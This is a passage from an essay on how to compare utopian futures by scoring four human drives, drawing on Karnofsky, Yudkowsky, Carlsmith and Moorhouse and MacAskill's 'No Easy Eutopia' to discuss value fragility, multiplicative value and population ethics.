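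Ngo would like the benefits of both individualist and communal utopias, but he worries that material progress can damage social life. People who spend less time getting food and shelter can live more independently, and they have more time to compete for status. He doesn't know how to solve this. In an individualist utopia, a woman could leave for ten years to study another planet's oceans, which would be excellent for experience and learning. But people who may leave for a decade at any time are harder to build a life around, so her neighbours couldn't rely on her as fully as they could in a communal utopia.

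In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky arranges utopias from conservative to radical. The most conservative is today's world without cancer. In the most radical, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, perhaps by repeating one pleasant moment with no memory of the earlier ones. In between, people have good health and enough to live on, and many make elaborate art, games and scientific discoveries, but they still envy and mock one another. In a slightly more radical version, meditation has made nearly everyone calmer and kinder. Karnofsky thinks more radical utopias sound more perfect but also duller, more uniform and more alien.

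The most radical utopia does very badly by the four drives, because nobody there learns anything or is close to anyone. Futures in the middle of the range are harder to judge. In one artwork, the viewer lives through about 50 years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage and a divorce, so that a song at the end will have its full effect. This might be an extraordinary experience, but the viewer would return to her real husband with decades of memories he didn't share.

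In Karnofsky's own favourite future, each person starts in a waiting room with doors to four different worlds, picks one, and decides in advance how they can reconsider. Anyone can design another world and add a door. This respects differences in taste, but a couple who want different doors must either separate or give up their preferred worlds. People may also choose to forget that the waiting room exists, which could make their new life more absorbing but would hide an important truth about it from them.

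Learning and wonder can conflict too. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky describes trying to invent a better world that would offend his own values. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he imagined a society without textbooks, where discussing science in public was as rude as giving away the end of a film. People could then make discoveries for themselves, and he began to find the idea attractive. But few people could work out the structure of the atom on their own, so most would probably know much less. Yudkowsky warns that being shocking doesn't make an idea right.

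### Losing one component

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) concerns futures that lack a component of value altogether. He argues that unless human values shape the future in detail, it will contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but never gets bored, so it repeats its best experience forever, as the cheesecake machine does. Another mind values the feelings of love and discovery but doesn't care whether either is real, so it simulates them for itself, as an experience machine would. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

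*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* notes that each of these examples leaves out a single dimension of value, although Yudkowsky's thesis is more general. He writes in *In Praise of Boredom* that he would put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities, and he thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

Multiplying the scores explains how one loss could ruin a whole future. A future that scored 10 on three drives and 0 on wonder would have a sum of 30, the same as C, but a product of 0. But multiplication doesn't make small mistakes disastrous. If one of B's scores fell from 7 to 6.9, its product would fall by only 1.4 per cent.

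Small mistakes in a goal become dangerous when someone pursues it with great power. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply the scores for the four drives, and a planner has 28 points to divide among them.

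| What the planner does | Resulting scores | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies, valuing all four equally | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2,401 |
| Multiplies, giving wonder a third as much weight as each other drive | 8.4, 8.4, 8.4, 2.8 | about 1,660 |
| Multiplies, but leaves out wonder | 9⅓, 9⅓, 9⅓, 0 | 0 |
| Adds, valuing wonder slightly less than the others | 10, 10, 8, 0 | 0 |

The planner who multiplies but gives wonder too little weight still achieves 69 per cent of the best result. The planner who adds makes a seemingly smaller mistake about wonder but achieves nothing, because every point goes to the other drives until they are full. A less powerful planner might have left some wonder in the world by accident. So value is fragile only under certain combinations of the correct rule, the planner's rule and the planner's power.

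Yudkowsky's example of boredom is also open to doubt. If a mind with no memory of earlier repetitions enjoys the same wonderful day a million times, each day still seems good for that mind. Repetition may make the future much worse than it could have been without making it worthless. A man who eats the same lunch and walks the same route every day can also have a good life. Yudkowsky could reply that such a man still has some capacity for boredom. That may be true, but then a future shaped by someone with only a little of each human value might be fairly good.

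### When value behaves like a product

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how likely people are to reach a very good future if humanity survives but makes no serious effort to find and promote the best outcome. They give near-term extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two. A future is worth 0.3 if having it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of near-term extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great".

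Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances, nature recovers, and animals suffer very little. Many people would consider this mostly great, but they argue that it could have a serious flaw its inhabitants don't notice. For much of history, people saw little wrong with slavery. Future people might similarly mistreat conscious machines, or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural.

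To show how one flaw could matter so much, they treat a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, a version of the essay with footnotes, gives an example with six scores (0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87). They average 0.78, but their product is 0.021, almost entirely because of the 0.03.

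By the same reasoning, if the best feasible future scored 10 on all four drives, B would have only 24 per cent of its value (0.7⁴). A future with four equal scores would need about 8.4 on each to be mostly great. The model also implies that we should prefer a 25 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 75 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of B. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the common-sense utopia seems intuitively much better than a gamble of this kind, but they think this intuition is mistaken. Someone who trusts the intuition more than the model has a good reason not to multiply the scores.

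Another weakness of multiplying the drives is that each one needs its own zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill's choice of extinction as the zero for a future's overall value is legitimate, but it doesn't set a zero for each factor. If we multiply the four drives, a world of loving, learned and well-travelled people who never feel wonder is worth exactly as much as extinction, which seems plainly wrong. Consciousness is a better candidate for a factor, because without it nobody can enjoy anything else. A sensible rule might multiply by consciousness and add most other goods.

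The average product of 1/32 assumes that the five factors are independent. They may be related, because a free, well-informed society might handle many issues well for the same reasons. If all five always had the same value, the average product would be 1/6. Real factors are probably somewhere in between, so the result depends on how closely they are related, which nobody has measured.

One reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, objected that if value depends on very many factors, people who fix one will still get many others wrong, so the future will remain close to worthless. The reply was that this is true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. In future A, for example, every score except wonder is already 10, so raising wonder from 1 to 10 would multiply the product by ten and make the future perfect.

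A future can also be very good even if its value is a tiny fraction of the best possible. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such a future as barren or neutral. Great futures may also be rare among possible futures without being unlikely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them.

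### What the scores leave out

The scores so far measure only the four drives and treat each future as if it were a single person, which hides injustice. Suppose that in the future where a tenth of the people work under guard, those people score 0 on every drive and everyone else scores 10. Each drive then averages 9, which gives a sum of 36 and a product of 6,561, and this future beats A, B and C under all three rules. Multiplying each person's scores before averaging doesn't help, since the result is 9,000. Only Kitcher's separate requirement to take account of other people's wishes would exclude this future.

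The scores also leave out suffering. A future could match A's scores and still keep tens of billions of farmed animals in misery, as people do today. A fifth score for freedom from suffering would help, but we would still need to decide how to combine it with the others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how difficult it is to weigh good against bad on views that limit how good a future can be. They consider two approaches, and both give results that are hard to believe. Suppose one happy solar system achieves half the maximum value, and the same amount of suffering does equal harm. The first approach applies limits to the good and the bad separately, then combines them. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars would then fall short of mostly great if even one part in 10²² of its resources went to suffering, because that would be a solar system's worth of misery. The second approach subtracts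 the bad from the good before applying a limit. A universe with a million galaxies of happiness, a million of misery and one extra happy solar system would then be mostly great.

The scores also leave out the number of people, and how population should affect the ranking doesn't follow from the fact that people seek friends and knowledge. Suppose A has one billion people and B has ten billion, and treat the average of the four scores as each person's well-being, which is 7.75 in A and 7 in B. If we add up everyone's well-being, B ranks higher, with 70 billion to A's 7.75 billion. If we count only well-being above a critical level, say 7, A ranks higher, with 0.75 billion to B's zero. A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests multiplying average well-being by a function of population that rises more slowly as numbers grow, an idea the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed earlier.

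### Ruling out the worst futures

We may still be able to use the drives to identify very bad futures even if we can't use them to rank the good ones. The World State in *Brave New World* might score 3 on experience, 1 on intimacy, 1 on learning and 0 on wonder. A, B and C all score higher on every drive, so any rule that gives each drive some weight puts the World State last. We don't need to agree on a common unit or a true zero for this.

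Ranking one future above another only when it does better on every drive settles few cases. If scores on the four drives were unrelated and never tied, one of two futures would beat the other on all four only one time in eight. With Nussbaum's ten capabilities, that would happen one time in 512. A longer list leaves out less but settles fewer comparisons, unless the items tend to rise and fall together.

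We can settle more cases by considering which weights are reasonable. A village where people love one another but learn almost nothing might score 5, 8, 1 and 1. B doesn't beat it on intimacy, but the village would have a higher weighted total only if intimacy had more than fourteen times the weight of each other drive. Few people would weight intimacy that heavily, so we can rank the village below B without agreeing on exact weights.

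A minimum score is less reliable. If every future must score at least 2 on each drive, future A fails because it has too little wonder, although many people would be delighted to live there. If the minimum is 1, A passes, but so does a miserable future that scores 1 on every drive. We can't determine from the drives where to set the minimum.

A future that does better on every drive can still be worse overall if the list of drives leaves out something important. The harder future beats the comfortable one on all four drives, for example, but that ranking doesn't account for child deaths. Karnofsky's survey suggests that such omissions are serious. No complete utopia averaged as much as 4 out of 5, but a world where nobody goes hungry, a world without violent conflict and a world without racial or gender discrimination each averaged at least 4.5. People agreed most about ending hunger, violence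 and discrimination, which the four drives don't directly measure.

The drives are therefore much better for identifying empty futures than cruel ones. They count against a world of people repeating one pleasant moment, but not against a brilliant society that keeps a tenth of its people under guard. To reject both kinds of future, we have to apply Kitcher's requirement and a similar test for severe suffering first, then compare the remaining futures by the drives.

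People may not need to choose a winner among the futures that pass. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill would rather aim for "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself toward a near-best future. For example, people in C could decide to spend less time exploring and more time with friends, while people in A might find it harder to recover a sense of wonder if they no longer noticed its absence. That is a reason to prefer starting from C, even for someone who can't say which of the two is better.
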